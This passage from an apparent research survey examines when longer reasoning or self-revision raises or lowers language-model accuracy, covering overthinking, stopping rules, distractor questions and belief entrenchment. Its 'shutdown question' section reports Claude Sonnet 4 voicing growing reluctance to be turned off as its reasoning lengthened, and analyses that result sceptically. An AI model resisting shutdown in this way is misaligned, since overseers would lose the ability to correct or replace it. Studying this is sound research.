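A model can reach the right answer partway through its chain of thought, keep reasoning, and finish with a wrong one. Researchers saw something similar before reasoning models existed, when they asked ordinary models to check their own work. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 arithmetic word problems without telling it which were wrong, and the number it got right fell from 191 to 183.

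Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that these totals don't show how many answers GPT-4 repaired and how many it spoiled. It had only nine mistakes to repair, so it may have repaired none and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. Either way, a model that starts at 95.5% can lose far more from a second look than it can gain. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, it got 195 of 200 right.

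The 2024 paper *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* found that models like o1 spent many tokens on very simple problems and gained almost no accuracy.

Since then, developers have trained models to check and correct themselves as they reason, so much of the reconsidering now happens inside a single chain. Asking for a separate revision still gives mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this on 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on arithmetic word problems, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. On the passage questions, average accuracy fell under all five prompts Zhang compared, but least under a neutral one. Prompts that pushed harder for a change of answer mostly led models to change more right answers to wrong ones.

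*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models correct an error in text from another source more readily than the same error in their own output. Adding a correction marker, a word that signals second thoughts, reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average. That fits the earlier finding that inserting "Wait" helps more than just preventing a model from stopping.

### Repairing and spoiling over many rounds

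The first section's formula for repaired and spoiled answers can be applied round after round. If each round repairs a wrong answer with probability g and spoils a right one with probability b, a share a of right answers becomes

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)g

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses an equivalent formula for a single question. Accuracy stops changing when the answers spoiled, ab, balance the answers repaired, (1 − a)g. That happens when

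a = g/(g + b)

With g = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the limit is 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap:

| Rounds | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% |

So a model at 60% should continue, and one at 90% should stop. The limit equals the break-even chance r/(r + s) in the first section. If a perfect check protects every right answer, b is zero and the limit is 100%. This is why GPT-4 could not lose accuracy when Huang and colleagues told it which answers to revise.

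Zhang's counts give real values for g and b. The limits in the last column follow from the formula:

| Model and task | Before | After one revision | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 43.0% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 79.5% | 86.1% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 88.2% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% |

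The two Llama models corrected the same share of their mistakes, and the larger one changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because its initial accuracy was above its limit.

The formula is too optimistic about later rounds because the model fixes the easy mistakes first. Suppose half of a model's mistakes are slips that it repairs 40% of the time in each round, and half are misunderstandings that it never repairs. The overall repair rate is 20% in the first round and 15% of the remaining mistakes in the second, and it keeps falling. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) ran up to five passes and found almost no gain after the first revision.

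Better models may have a lower g. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a DeepSeek model's. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while the DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and no more after that. The hypothesis rests on a few older models, but it would explain why models often can't fix an answer even when they know it is wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, five models were told which of their answers to four-option questions were wrong, and they did only 1.1 to 7.4 points better than with unaided reflection.

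How often a model spoils a correct answer also depends on what it reads as it reconsiders. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already worked. The model broke 28 of them when it revised alone, and 100 when it also had material written by another model.

### Interrupting the chain

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how accuracy changes within a single chain of reasoning. The researchers gave 963 questions to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and each model wrote 16 chains per question. They cut each chain about every 256 tokens, drew 16 answers at each cut, and compared accuracy at the chain's best cut with accuracy at its end.

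On average, the end was 9.0 points worse than the best cut. The loss ranged from 5.6 points for Qwen3-30B to 13.4 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It also varied by subject:

| Questions | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy after the full chain | Loss since the best cut | Share of tokens after the best cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 69.1% | 94.6% | 1.8 points | 79% |
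| AIME (harder competition problems) | 13.1% | 67.2% | 4.9 points | 57% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 12.4 points | 60% |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 17.0 points | 61% |

The MATH problems had the most surplus reasoning and the smallest loss, so most of that surplus was wasted rather than harmful. Even where the loss was largest, the full chain did far better than no reasoning.

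In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models give an answer after every reasoning step and recorded whether each answer was right. They mainly tested five models that reason about images. They then used another model to classify the mistakes in 4,842 chains that had reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one. The models misread the image or drew a conclusion that didn't follow more often than they made calculation errors, which were never the most common type for any model on any test. For example, one model correctly counted 6 bricks, then claimed that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to 5.

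A model may also abandon an answer openly. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to make a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens. They examined 80 cases where the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, it explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16 it tried another method and made a mistake, and in 10 its text became repetitive and unfocused.

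The paper's figures for how often this happens are hard to trust. It reports a peak accuracy of 55.8% on 60 problems that the model apparently answered once at each budget, but 33 right answers would be 55.0% and 34 would be 56.7%. It also describes a count of all the answers spoiled from a given budget onward. That count cannot grow as the starting budget rises, yet the reported one climbs from 31 to 83.

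### How hindsight exaggerates the loss

Finding the best stopping point requires the answer key, and using the key this way counts lucky guesses as solutions. A model that guesses at random among four options each time it is interrupted will have a correct final answer 25% of the time. But if it guesses independently at ten points, at least one guess will be right 94% of the time, so it appears to lose 69 percentage points by failing to stop.

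Caldarella and colleagues' measure has this weakness because it counts a question as solved at the first right answer. By this measure, Qwen3 would have scored 77.9% on the four-option GPQA questions instead of 55.8%. Answers at neighboring points in a real chain are far from independent, so luck explains less here than in the invented case. They reply that models lost right answers on 24% of solved free-form questions but only 11% of solved multiple-choice questions, where luck should matter more. This argument is reasonable, but the two groups also contain different questions. Their AIME results are weaker evidence because Qwen3's scores there are all exact twelfths, which suggests that they come from very few problems.

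Guan and colleagues drew 16 answers at each cut, which reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. If a model's true chance of being right were 50% at all of 30 cuts, the best of the 30 measured scores would average about 75%, an apparent loss of 25 points even though the true chance never changed. The measured loss did shrink with more answers per cut, from 11.1 points with 4 to 9.0 with 16. This noise is greatest when the chance is near 50% and small when the model is nearly always right, so it may also account for part of the difference between science and MATH.

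Choosing one token limit per question for all 16 chains is less affected by luck than choosing a separate limit for each chain. With perfect hindsight, the shared limit raised accuracy from 72% to about 76%, while separate limits raised it to about 81%.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou and colleagues) used a better design. It took the first checkpoint at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer to a MATH problem, whether or not the original chain ended correctly. The model then generated four new continuations from each of these 379 checkpoints. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%. At 348 of the checkpoints, all four continuations kept the right answer.

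Zhou and colleagues calculate that perfect stopping would add 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. A model without the answer key would gain less, because it would also stop at wrong answers that more reasoning would have corrected. The loss Guan and colleagues measured on MATH was similarly small. The larger losses in science and programming remain uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics.

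### Why a model abandons a right answer

The simplest explanation is that errors accumulate. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 61% of 50-step chains contain no error, compared with 37% of 100-step chains. Once the model has the right answer, further steps can only introduce errors, so accuracy should fall steadily as it continues.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues counts against this. At 90 points where the small model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and that the correct answer was something else. The model was then right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it continued reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the false sentence. So at least in mathematics, a model can recover from a mistake partway through its reasoning.

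Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, instead blame limits of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. As the chain grows, attention spreads more thinly and the model loses track of exact details, so each step is more likely to contain an error than the last. Their formula for GPT-4o gives a 0.02 + 0.001d chance of an error at step d. Under this formula, about half of 22-step chains are free of errors, compared with about 64% if the chance stayed at 2%.

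Researchers tested twelve models on puzzles about rearranging a row of items by swapping neighbors. Training on solutions of the ideal length should help a great deal if the models' main problem is choosing reasoning chains of the wrong length, but very little if the limit is attention. Training a Llama model on 5,000 such solutions raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. Telling the models how many moves a puzzle needed added 3.6 to 6.9 points. Giving them a program that could solve the puzzles raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

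These results suggest that models need a tool for long sequences of exact steps, but they provide less evidence about overthinking, because Guo and colleagues varied how many moves a puzzle required, not how long a model continued after solving it. They also fine-tuned only one model, and they estimate that the measured spread of attention accounts for only about a tenth of the rise in errors.

A third possibility is that the model has the answer but fails to recognize that it is finished. If so, final answers should appear well before the end of the chain. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found this in five models, where 41 to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. Better stopping should also recover a lot of accuracy, but in mathematics it recovers about two points. Hu and colleagues conclude in their survey that reflection while answering largely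 confirms the answer and rarely changes it, so most of the extra text does no harm.

None of these explanations accounts for how unevenly the losses are spread across problems. When Zhou and colleagues ran eight fresh chains on each of 367 problems, ten problems produced 40% of the losses. On five problems, the model lost a right answer in at least five of the eight chains, whereas an even spread would predict no such problems. Accumulating errors or fading attention should affect long chains in general, so a more likely cause in these cases is a particular wrong answer that the model tends to favor whenever it reconsiders the problem. Researchers can deliberately build tempting wrong answers into a question, as the next section describes.

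### Stopping early

Early-stopping methods try to save tokens without knowing the correct answer. Some stop when the answer has stayed the same at several checkpoints, or when the model seems confident, sometimes based on its internal activations. Others set a token limit before the model starts, or determine whether it should reason at all.

Guan and colleagues estimate that perfect stopping could match the accuracy of full reasoning with about 14% of the tokens. A perfect token limit for each question would need 35%, and a perfect choice between no reasoning and full reasoning would need 71%. These estimates are also optimistic because they rely on hindsight, and the three published methods the team tested all fell short of them.

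Zhou and colleagues tried 44 versions of stopping rules on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 21 on the 7-billion one. None raised accuracy while saving tokens. On the smaller model, the rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points. One of these rules stopped when successive answers agreed. It cut the average from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5%. Caldarella and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy, from 66.5% to 63.2%, when they stopped chains after the answer had stayed the same for two steps. That cut the average chain from 17.2 steps to 5.1, which may be worthwhile when tokens are expensive.

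A repeated answer is a poor signal to stop reasoning, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as steadily as a right one. Suppose a rule stops 100 chains of reasoning when 65 have the right answer. If continuing would have corrected 15 wrong answers and made 3 right ones wrong, stopping leaves accuracy at 65% instead of 77%.

As the first section showed, predicting whether the chain will end in a correct answer isn't enough to decide when to stop. An accurate forecast of the final result has the martingale property whether continuing helps or hurts, because it already accounts for the remaining reasoning. A steady forecast is therefore no evidence that the present answer is as good as the final one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model's chance of ending with a correct answer hardly changed after the false sentence, but its immediate answer was usually wrong. A stopping rule based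 only on the immediate answer could have stopped there and returned a wrong answer.

Stopping early lowers accuracy most on hard questions. In Guan and colleagues' results, skipping reasoning lowered scores by 26 points on MATH and 54 on AIME. According to *When More Thinking Hurts*, accuracy on the easiest MATH problems peaks at around 1,500 tokens, but on the hardest it keeps rising until about 8,000. A limit that suits the easy problems would stop the model too soon on the hard ones, and *DyCon* (2026) likewise concludes that no single fixed threshold works.

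Zhang tested a related approach to separate revisions, in which a learned rule uses features of the first answer to determine whether the model should revise it. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with the rule. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every rule was tested on fresh questions.

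A stopping rule is worth using only if it beats both always stopping and always revising. On the questions about cause and correlation, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 56.1% both with its first answers and with the learned rule. The rule therefore appeared harmless, but always revising would have scored 83.7%.

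## Distractors and false cues: where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Some questions contain a tempting wrong answer, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to settle on it. In 2025, Gema and colleagues, whose fruit-counting questions appeared in the first section, assembled several sets of such questions and tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen on them.

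### Imposed and natural lengths

In the imposed-budget design, the researchers told the model in capital letters to use all of a set number of tokens, such as 1,024 or 16,384. For the lowest setting, they switched thinking off in the Claude models and gave the open models an empty block of reasoning. OpenAI's models had no option to turn thinking off, so the researchers ran them only at low, medium and high effort.

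The natural-length design sets no budget. The researchers ranked the five answers to each question from shortest to longest and compared the answers across ranks, so every question counts equally at each rank.

Both designs have a weakness. An order to write 16,000 tokens about two pieces of fruit is so strange that a model might add irrelevant details just to fill the space. The researchers checked this with a third set of instructions, which told the model it didn't have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on the fruit questions as the budget grew, so the order to fill it can't be the only cause.

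When a model chooses how long to reason, confusion may cause both the extra length and the error. Suppose a model misreads the question at the start of one attempt in five. Whenever it does, it writes more than usual and gets the answer wrong; otherwise it answers correctly. Of five attempts, the shortest is almost certain to be right, because it is wrong only if the model misreads the question all five times. The longest is right only if the model never misreads it, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Accuracy falls steeply with length, but stopping sooner would not have corrected any of the wrong attempts, because the model had already misread the question.

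### Two pieces of fruit

One of the fruit questions adds that a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that the two fruits are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 questions of this kind, each with one to five irrelevant statements.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% in both designs, while DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30%, but only at natural length. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect at every imposed budget. The two Qwen models improved with a little reasoning compared with none, then levelled off.

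When the irrelevant material was Python code instead of probabilities, Opus 4's accuracy fell further, to about 80%. The OpenAI models improved with more reasoning on these questions, but their accuracy stayed below Opus 4's lowest.

In the chains of thought that lead to this mistake, the model starts with the probabilities, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the probabilities. It tries to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible in most exams, because they give only the numbers needed.

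Some distractors have little effect on accuracy. Gema and colleagues also tried remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases and AI alignment, and accuracy never fell by more than about two points. Even the remark that 90% of models agree with a user who thinks the total is 4 did little damage, perhaps because a false answer on its own gave the model nothing to calculate.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, used the same fruit questions to examine attention in a small Qwen model. When the model answered wrongly, it had attended much more to the irrelevant text than when it answered correctly. This doesn't establish that the attention caused the error, since a model that has already begun to use the probabilities will also attend to them.

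### Questions that look like famous puzzles

The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. One of Gema and colleagues' questions describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. (Google DeepMind put a question of this sort on a recruitment page in February 2025, to catch applicants who were using language models.)

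Models often began by saying that the problem resembled the birthday paradox, then applied the solution they remembered. Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew. Once a model has mistaken the question for another one, it mostly uses the extra reasoning to continue the wrong solution.

Adding irrelevant statements to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, though it had lowered accuracy on the fruit questions. The researchers think the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognize, so the model was more likely to read the actual question. The same kind of clutter can therefore hurt or help, depending on whether it supplies a false cue or hides one. This is fairly strong evidence that recognizing the puzzle was the problem.

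### Guessing students' grades

In the grades task, which contains no trick, the model reads about a student's habits, including hours of study, sleep and stress, and predicts a grade between 0 and 10. Among the real students in the data, study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with grades, so they account for about half of the variation (0.73² = 0.53). Sleep and stress account for far less.

With no reasoning, Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, they followed study hours less and sleep and stress more, and its errors grew. This makes sense because anyone can think of plausible reasons why a tired or anxious student would do badly, but those reasons don't show how many points a student loses after a bad night's sleep.

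Worked examples largely solved the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades, the models based their predictions on the most similar ones, and longer reasoning did no harm except in o3-mini. In terms of Elga's distinction between information and judgment, the examples supplied information that the models lacked and could not have got by reasoning longer about sleep.

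Even without examples, only four of the nine models made larger errors as they reasoned more under imposed budgets: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Qwen3-32B made smaller errors, and the other four showed no clear trend.

### Logic grids

The last main task is a set of 200 logic puzzles that give clues about several people and ask, for example, which position the designer is in. The solver fills in a grid, from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, and all but the largest puzzles include distracting clues.

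Here the two designs gave opposite results for some models. Under imposed budgets, the three Claude models and o3-mini solved more puzzles with more reasoning, though Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered. The others had no clear trend, although the paper describes DeepSeek R1's results as a pronounced decline in one place and as flat to noisy in another. At natural length, all nine models did worse in their longer answers. In the shortest answers, the models went through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and second-guessed sound deductions.

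Running out of tokens probably doesn't explain the failures. Even an 8 by 8 grid takes only about 6,400 tokens if the model makes no wrong turns, and the limit was 16,000.

### Counting the gains and losses

Gema and colleagues count a trend as clear if accuracy changes by more than two points and the confidence intervals don't overlap, with a similar rule for errors in predicted grades. If the grades task with and without examples counts as two tasks, there are five tasks and nine models, or 45 combinations in each design:

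| Design | Better with more reasoning | Worse with more reasoning | No clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed budgets | 11 | 11 | 23 |
| Natural length | 0 | 21 | 24 |

When models choose how long to reason, every clear trend shows accuracy falling with length, as you would expect if confused attempts run long. Imposed budgets better match the decision a model faces, which is whether to reason longer about the current question. Under those budgets, the gains and losses are equal, even though the researchers built the tasks to produce losses. Eight of the eleven losses come from Claude models, so the results reflect that model family as much as long reasoning.

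The effect didn't appear on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which contains irrelevant details. Larger budgets barely changed the accuracy of the three models tested. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, fewer than on the fruit questions, so this is weak evidence that very long reasoning would be harmless on them.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gave models the same questions at least 30 times. It measured how much of their error was systematic, meaning the same wrong answer each time, and how much was inconsistency. On PhD-level science questions, the study split each question's answers at the median length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but much less consistent. Larger reasoning budgets, however, raised accuracy.

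Repeated attempts can fix inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the inconsistency shrank in proportion to the number of attempts, but the systematic error did not change. In the invented example above, taking a majority vote of five attempts raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. So if a model notices that it has written thousands of tokens about an apple and an orange, it would probably do better to start again than to trust the answer or keep going.

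### The shutdown question

Gema and colleagues also gave the models some older safety tests, including 953 questions about being turned off. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which has to say whether it is okay with that. As the models reasoned longer under imposed budgets, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71 or 72%.

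Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote about "a deep reluctance" to lose the ability to interact and help people, although it also questioned whether this preference was real or simulated. At 1,024 tokens, it already acknowledged some preference for continuing, but in drier, more practical language.

The test treats accepting shutdown as the safe answer, so the longer answers score as less aligned. A developer who tested only Sonnet 4's quick answers would have overestimated how often it accepts being turned off, and the researchers sensibly recommend testing at every length. But the test records what a model writes about an imaginary case, so a model could write that it would rather continue and still do nothing to prevent its shutdown. Most of the other 14 safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

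The longer answers may be more candid, since a flat denial sounds like a stock reply and admitting uncertainty about one's own preferences seems more honest. But an answer is candid only if it matches something that was in the model before it answered, and nobody had an independent way to check that. A model told to write 16,000 tokens about how it feels will write a lot about feelings, and may then pick the option that fits what it has just written. In that case, the reasoning created a reluctance that wasn't there before. The rise in o3's acceptance doesn't settle the question, because the two models may simply differ.

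Longer reasoning may also simply make some answers more random. Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about disconnection, and it switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They chose that question because its answers varied unusually widely, so answers to most questions are steadier. Still, if longer reasoning turns some firm answers into random choices between two options, the overall rate will drift towards 50%, and a move from 60% to 47% looks a lot like that.

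"Neither" seems the safest reading. The figures show that Sonnet 4's stated attitude to shutdown depended on how long it reasoned, but they give no reason to treat the longer answer as its considered view. At a minimum, that would require its answers to agree across repeated attempts and to match how it behaves when somebody actually tries to shut it down.

### What has changed in 2026

The original experiment is now hard to repeat on models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which always reason at least a little. The closest recent tests use different questions, and on several of them longer reasoning makes models less likely to be distracted.

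*QMFOL* (2026) is a set of logic problems to which its creators added up to 20 distractors. Each figure comes from 576 problems:

| Model and setting | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |

High effort raised accuracy by 30 points on the clean problems and almost 42 on the cluttered ones, so reasoning helped more when there were distractors. High effort got 3.6% of the cluttered problems wrong, so when exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the high-effort answer at least 92% of the time.

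This is consistent with the fruit results. GPT-5.4's quick answers to the logic problems were often wrong, so reasoning had many errors to correct. Opus 4 was already nearly perfect when it answered the fruit questions quickly, which left little room to improve and made reasoning much more likely to introduce errors than fix them.

A fairer comparison needs easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. They measured how often a model answered all four variants correctly in all four attempts at each one. This standard is strict, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would meet it only 61% of the time. Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic questions than on visual perception questions, which produced 73% of the wrong answers.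 But Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which again leaves room for reasoning to help.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading passage to tasks from a graduate economics exam. Models that reason by default were much more accurate overall than models that can't reason (66.5% against 44.3%), but the passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points in every group, so reasoning didn't make the models any harder to mislead.

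Whether reasoning makes open models more prone to distraction depends on the model. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), several models, including some that weren't reasoning models, solved every four-step deduction even with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. Thinking made the smaller standard Qwen3 models worse at this, but it helped the Qwen3 models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token.

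Distractors that resemble the question are usually the most harmful. Lee and colleagues added different kinds of irrelevant text to eleven benchmarks and tested seven models, mostly from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question. The closer the resemblance, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. The researchers call this inverse scaling. But their experiment has the same weakness as the natural-length design, because a misleading text could lengthen the reasoning and separately cause the error.

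They also tried to remove this weakness through training. With the misleading texts, rewarding a small Qwen model for correct final answers raised its average score from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4.

Some failures are partly due to flawed test questions. In 2024, researchers at Apple reported that adding irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with newly written remarks on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and reproduced the large drop. Another model then checked whether each remark was irrelevant, and found that many weren't. If a problem mentions that officials later changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, a careful reader may well adjust the score. On the 117 of 945 questions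 that passed the check, no model's accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. This was true even of GPT-4o, so the improvement came from better questions, not newer models.

This defense doesn't apply to the fruit questions, because the probability that an apple is a particular variety doesn't affect how many apples there are. It also doesn't address the effect of reasoning length, which the retest didn't vary. But it is a reason not to treat every use of an odd detail as a failure of reasoning.

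The clearest recent case of longer reasoning doing harm involves questions that have no definite answer. For example, if Amy and Carl are both taller than Bob, it is unclear whether Amy is taller than Carl. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) assigned models five lengths of reasoning, from none upwards, and measured how often they recognized that a question was indeterminate. They recognized this 77.1% of the time with no reasoning, 66.5% with the shortest reasoning and 62.1% with the longest. On the control questions, reasoning lowered scores by less than two points on average. Because the experimenters set the length, the drop can't be due to confused models reasoning for longer, as it could be if the models chose the length themselves.

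Longer reasoning may lower accuracy when a model is asked whether a tenant can leave early and the lease doesn't mention it. The right answer is that the lease doesn't settle the matter, but a model that spends an hour looking for a yes or a no may well end up wrongly giving one.

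## Forecasts and disputed opinions

A model asked whether a landlord will sue a tenant who moves out early can give one probability immediately and another after an hour of reasoning, but nobody can tell which was better until the landlord sues or decides not to. Other questions, such as whether rent control is fair, will never be settled by an event. On questions like these, longer reasoning might correct the model's first impression or just collect arguments for it. Even without known answers, we can look for problems in the reasoning by checking whether the model's changes of mind are predictable.

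### Predictable changes of mind

Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance that the landlord will sue, and its record on many similar questions shows that an hour of reasoning would raise the forecast to 85%. If the model treats that reasoning as reliable, it should forecast 85% now, as Reflection requires. Otherwise, it should stay at 70% even after the reasoning reaches 85%. Staying at 70% while planning to adopt the 85% makes no sense, and a bookie could profit from the difference between the two forecasts.

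This combination violates the martingale property, which the logical inductor satisfies in the long run. If b is the model's present credence and Δb is the change that reasoning will make to it, the property is

E(Δb | b = p) = 0, for every p

So the average change from any current credence must be zero. Individual changes can still be large, as in the lease example, so a single move from 70% to 85% proves nothing. Researchers have to look for a pattern across many questions.

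### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for one particular pattern, in which a model moves further in the direction it already leans. They fitted a straight line to the changes:

Δb = β₁b + β₀ + ε

Here β₀ is a constant and ε is what the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If it is 0.1, a credence that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.06 further upwards than one that starts at 0.2. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment, and regard it as a statistical concept related to confirmation bias.

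The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket. The disputed opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views they hold strongly and invite others to argue against them. For paper review, the model read the abstract and reviews of a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference and decided whether to accept it. The researchers ran the models with no system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that ordered the model to argue only for its existing belief.

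That makes 54 combinations in which the models used a chain of thought, and the score was positive in 51 of them. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. The reported average for paper review is 0.086, but it counts negative scores as positive. With the correct signs, the average is about 0.057. All three negative scores came from paper review under the prompt that told the model to stick to its belief, which is odd because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment.

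These numbers describe a single step of reasoning, so even small ones can add up over several steps. If a score of 0.037 held for ten steps, the gap between two credences would grow by about 44%, so credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would end up 0.29 apart instead of 0.2.

A prompt encouraging critical thinking made little difference. The average score across all the setups was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with no prompt. The researchers also had two copies of a model debate each other from opposing positions. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate setups had a score clearly different from zero. Debate did worse in paper review, where several scores were above 0.15.

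In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to have worse (higher) Brier scores. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. With a chain of thought, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above it. He and colleagues found no such link in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of quality.

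### Entrenched or underconfident?

A predictable change shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the first credence instead of the reasoning. Imagine two models that each put half of their claims at 0.6 and the other half at 0.4. After reasoning, both move the first group to 0.8 and the second to 0.2. Both have a Martingale Score of 2, which is enormous. The only difference is in how often the claims turn out true:

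| | Claims at 0.6 that are true | Claims at 0.4 that are true | Brier score before reasoning | Brier score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident model | 80% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Well-calibrated model | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The first model should defer to its longer reasoning and the second shouldn't, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. Underconfidence also occurs in practice. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes questions whose answers nobody could know, and strong models reported 25% confidence on these even when their guesses were right far more often than that.

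A score of zero doesn't show that the reasoning is good. A model that never changes its credences scores zero, and so does one that raises every credence by 0.1, although anyone could predict that change.

You need outcomes to tell entrenchment from underconfidence. The forecasting data include them, but the evidence is mixed. The link with worse Brier scores suggests that strongly entrenched setups are more like the second model in the table. But that link compares different setups, and one that began with bad forecasts would have a poor Brier score however it reasoned. He and colleagues also found that individual changes had a small tendency to move towards the truth. So on average the reasoning seems to have helped slightly despite the entrenchment, except when the prompt told models to argue for their existing belief, in which case reasoning brought them no closer to the truth.

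Opinions on r/ChangeMyView have no outcomes to check them against, and the scores there are higher. A model that becomes surer of an opinion as it reasons may have started with too little confidence, or may be gaining confidence without good reason. The score can't distinguish between the two, so the extra confidence is weak evidence for the opinion.

He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and the chain of thought, and had it report its own belief, as an independent observer, before the first step and after each one. They didn't ask the reasoning models for their own credences. The score therefore measures how far the chain moved a reader in the direction that reader already leaned. Other judges, two of them human, gave similar readings, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. A quirk of GPT-4o is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the reasoning models might still have reported different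 beliefs. Random misreadings are less of a worry because they would hide entrenchment rather than create it. If a judge reads a starting belief of 0.6 as 0.7, for example, the measured rise is 0.1 too small.

The biggest gap is that He and colleagues didn't systematically study models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which now do most long reasoning. The one clear example they included, DeepSeek R1, was significantly less entrenched than the others, and its changes were more likely to be towards the truth. A result from one model isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models become as entrenched as GPT-4o did.

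### Making beliefs steadier

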